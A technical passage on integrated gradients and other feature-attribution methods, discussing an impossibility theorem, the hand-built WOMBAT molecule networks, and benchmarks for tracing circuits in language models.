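IG's poor results on tabular data are probably due partly to how the scores were interpreted in the first task. One of the two baselines was the mean of each feature. For the linear function $2y$ at $y=-1$, with a mean of 0, IG gives −2 because $y$ is below its baseline, even though raising $y$ raises the output. Dividing the score by the difference between $y$ and its baseline gives the correct slope of 2, but the experiment used the undivided score. The other baseline, each feature's minimum, avoids this problem and generally did better. The theorem is unaffected because it covers every way of interpreting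 the scores, including this division.

The objection doesn't explain the failures on images, where pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, so the zero baseline was already the minimum. With that baseline, a black pixel scores zero no matter how sensitive the model is to it, which may explain some of the failures. Using 20 integration steps may have added numerical error, but the theorem would still apply with more steps.

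### Replies and sequels

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the theorem is unsurprising because simple linear explanations obviously can't capture highly nonlinear models. It contrasts the theorem with its own result that attribution fails even for very simple functions when features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. But the theorem's counterexamples are simple too. Model B depends on one input and is made of two straight pieces. Complete scores for groups can't distinguish it from model A either, because neither model has interactions.

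IG satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, and all methods that satisfy them agree on the models in the proof. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* misreads the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, so that disagreement among methods is unavoidable. Methods do disagree, but for other reasons. In a comparison of six methods that the survey cites, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

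*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has a similar title but concerns a different problem. When two features are strongly correlated and equally useful, training can produce equally accurate models that rely on either one. In the paper's tests of SHAP, the order of two such features flipped between models nearly half the time. This is a reason to avoid drawing conclusions about the data from one model, but it is no objection to scores that describe that model, since models that rely on different features should receive different scores.

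The closest follow-up is *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* by Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), who call an explanation informative if it narrows down which functions the model could be. Plain derivatives fail this test when the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP fails it when the model could be any decision tree. The derivative's advantage over IG is therefore limited. It describes the model only near the input, and the size of that region depends on how sharply the model bends.

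Günther and colleagues also derive conditions under which explanations become informative, and a condition of this kind is easy to find for IG. Suppose that $F$ has one input and its slope changes by at most $B$ per unit. Then the slope at a point a fraction $t$ of the way along the line differs from the slope at $x$ by at most $B(1-t)|x-x'|$. Averaging over the line gives

$$\left|\frac{\mathrm{IG}}{x-x'}-F'(x)\right|\le\frac{B\,|x-x'|}{2}.$$

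For $4y-3y^2$, $B$ is 6. With a baseline of 0, the score of 1 shows only that the slope is between −2 and 4, so its sign is unknown. With a nearer baseline of 0.9, the score is −0.17, or −1.7 per unit, so the slope must be between −2 and −1.4, which makes it negative. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that a limit on how fast the output changes would not be enough, because the models in their proof can satisfy such a limit.

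They recommend defining the task precisely and then testing the model directly. In their example, ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, vary by 5%, and the model's output changes by at most one unit per unit of input. About 20,000 evaluations are then enough to detect a 1% change in output with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, so this works only when the user already suspects a small group of features.

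### What the scores can still support

The theorem does not affect the original use of integrated gradients, accounting for the difference between two outputs. If an insurer wants to explain why one customer's premium differs from a standard premium, both inputs are fixed and the amount to divide is the difference in premium. The insurer does not need to predict how the premium would respond to a further change.

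By the dummy property, an exact nonzero score, such as 0.9 for gender, also proves that the model's output depends on that feature somewhere between the baseline and the input. But a feature can score zero even when the output depends on it. For example, with a zero baseline, $y$ scores zero at $y=1$ in the function $y-y^2$.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made this reverse inference from Shapley values, concluding that eligibility criteria with values near zero had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. Their theorem is about inputs that vary continuously, so it doesn't directly cover criteria that are either applied or dropped, but the inference is still unsafe. For $y_1-2y_1y_2$ with both inputs switched on, IG and the Shapley value both assign zero to $y_1$, yet switching $y_1$ off raises the output from −1 to 0.

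### Models with known workings

When an explanation looks wrong, most tests can't show whether the explanation is bad or the model relies on something unexpected. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *WOMBAT* by setting the weights of 14 networks by hand. Each network takes a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds and detects one chemical pattern, such as a particular chain of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen atoms. Every network made no errors on molecules that contained its pattern and correctly classified more than five million that didn't.

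Since the decision rule is known, a correct explanation should rank the atoms in the pattern above all others. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen pattern atom outranks a randomly chosen other atom, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Matuszek and colleagues built two versions of each network. One takes the maximum over the atoms at its output, and the other uses a formula that never exceeds 1.

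| Mean ranking score over 14 patterns | Maximum output | Bounded output |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Sampled Shapley value | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Derivative times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Plain derivative | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |

The last three methods were designed for graph networks. With the bounded output, the plain derivative fails because the function is flat at the actual input, the problem IG was meant to solve. IG ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule for 11 of the 14 patterns, and in all but 214 of the 99,029 molecules overall.

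When the output is a maximum and a molecule contains several copies of a pattern, the derivative is passed to only one copy. If the copies tie along the whole line, IG credits whichever copy the software selects when it computes the derivative at a tie. This failure comes from that convention and from defining the right answer to include every copy, even though one is enough.

The errors with the bounded output are more revealing. In the worst case, pattern 4, IG failed on 15% of molecules. In one of them, a unit counts the carbon neighbours of a nitrogen atom. At a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline, each neighbour sends the unit $t^3$, because the message is a product of three quantities. With four neighbours, the unit computes

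$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4t^3-3),$$

which is zero until $t$ is about 0.91. One of the four carbons isn't part of the pattern, and removing it from the real molecule doesn't change the output. Near the end of the line, however, it helps to push the count over the threshold, so IG gives it a positive score, higher than those of some atoms in the pattern.

IG satisfies all its properties here, and more integration steps would not help. The carbon gets a score because the function does depend on it, but only when atoms are partly present, which never happens in the molecules chemists supply. An exact Shapley value that switched whole atoms on and off would give the carbon zero. However, the sampled version ranked the atoms perfectly in only 3 of 22 molecules for pattern 3. Larger samples improved its results, so its errors were at least partly numerical.

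Matuszek and colleagues then deliberately made IG's weakness worse by rebuilding the network for one small pattern with extra layers that pass signals along redundantly. The network's outputs on real molecules stayed the same, but the proportion of perfect IG explanations fell from 100% to 7.6%. Each extra layer multiplies the signal by the activity of neighbouring atoms, and the exponent rule gives every factor in a product a share, so the division rule is directly relevant to this result. The manipulation of the bank's lending model relied on the same freedom to change a function away from real data.

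Another network used a more conventional design to detect fluorine together with a carbon–oxygen double bond. IG's mean score was only 0.708, and none of its 9,999 explanations was perfect. IG missed the oxygen mainly because of the baseline. The network represents both oxygen and an absent atom by a vector of zeros, so the oxygen's features don't change between baseline and input. IG also missed the atom attached to the fluorine, because the network's output depends on whether that atom exists but not on its type, and the experiment represented absence by changing only the atoms' features.

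Matuszek and colleagues warn against using their benchmark as a ranking. Hand-built networks can show that a failure is possible and what causes it, but not how often it happens in trained networks.

### Internal components of language models

IG is better suited to tracing circuits in language models. Researchers run a model on two prompts, such as two sentences that call for different names at the end, and look for the components that account for the difference in output. The second prompt supplies the baseline, so every component's baseline value is one the model produces. Researchers usually try to explain the difference between the logits of the two answers.

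*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, compares two versions of IG, both with five steps. The first blends the input vectors of the two prompts, averages each component's derivative over the blends, and multiplies the average by the component's total change. The second blends the components' own values, one layer at a time, which takes more computation. *Attribution patching*, which takes less computation than either, uses one derivative at the original prompt.

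The first version isn't complete, because components can change unevenly even when the inputs change steadily. In the conductance example, with hidden units $h_1=4u(1-u)$ and $h_2=u$ and output $h_1h_2$, the first unit now scores zero and the second 2/3, so the scores sum to 2/3 although the output doesn't change. Scores for different layers also overlap, because one layer's effect passes through the next.

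This use relies mainly on linearity, because the quantity to explain is a difference between two logits. The exponent rule applies only in the second version, within a layer, where the components move together along a straight line. Continuity matters little, because the model is fixed and nobody replaces it with an approximation. The uniqueness theorems therefore give little reason to expect IG to do well here, so the evidence for it has to come from tests.

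Mueller and colleagues test a ranking by keeping the highest-scoring connections and giving the rest their values from the second prompt. They repeat this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and measure how far the circuit's logit difference is from the full model's, with 0 being best. They also trained a small model to use a known circuit, which let them check the ranking directly. A perfect score on that check is 1.

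| Method, applied to connections | Known circuit (higher is better) | Distance: name task, Qwen-2.5 | Distance: hard science questions, Llama-3.1 | Mean distance, 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| IG, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| IG, blended components | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

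Mueller and colleagues conclude that IG with blended inputs performs best on average, but its lead over a single derivative is small, and the single derivative does better on the science questions. IG helps more when the method ranks whole components instead of connections. It lowers the mean distance for components from 0.39 to 0.32, which is still far worse than the distances that attribution patching and both versions of IG achieve on connections.

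Measuring each connection's effect exactly, by replacing it alone, did surprisingly badly, scoring 0.28 on the known circuit, below a random ranking. This may be partly because the method required so much computation that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples. Also, the benchmark measures the effect of replacing thousands of connections at once, which the exact effect of replacing one need not predict.

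With so few steps, the details of the numerical approximation matter too. Arora and colleagues, whose one-pass method beat ten-pass IG in their study of neurons, note that the benchmark's IG with a single step takes its derivative at the second prompt. Attribution patching takes it at the original prompt, the opposite end of the same line, so comparing the two methods at one step gives no information about the integral.

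The method that currently leads the benchmark starts from something close to IG and then learns from the task. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives every component a score and trains the scores directly. Each training step draws a random circuit size and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to that size. Each component's value is replaced with a blend of its original and counterfactual values, in proportions set by its weight. Training adjusts the scores so that the blended model keeps its original output.

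At the start, all weights are equal, so every component is the same fraction of the way between the two prompts. The first training step, averaged over circuit sizes, gives a weighted version of IG with a constant subtracted from every score. Later steps account for how components work together in circuits of different sizes. On the benchmark's private test set, the method scored 5.6 on a measure of how much of the behaviour the circuits retain, while the runner-up scored 1.95.

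The paper gives two reasons why the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to this method. The first is that adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the method's ranking. That isn't enough, because subtracting a constant from IG scores only discards information, and the theorem covers every rule based on those scores. The second reason is sound, namely that the method trains on the task itself and doesn't need to satisfy completeness or linearity.

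The new method's lead also depends on the measure. The benchmark's score gives most weight to large circuits, and it can exceed 1 because a circuit can exaggerate the model's preference for an answer. *Matryoshka Attribution* therefore adds a measure that rewards small circuits for choosing the right answer. On this measure, IG comes close to the new method or beats it, depending on the type of component, unless the training is changed to favour small circuits.
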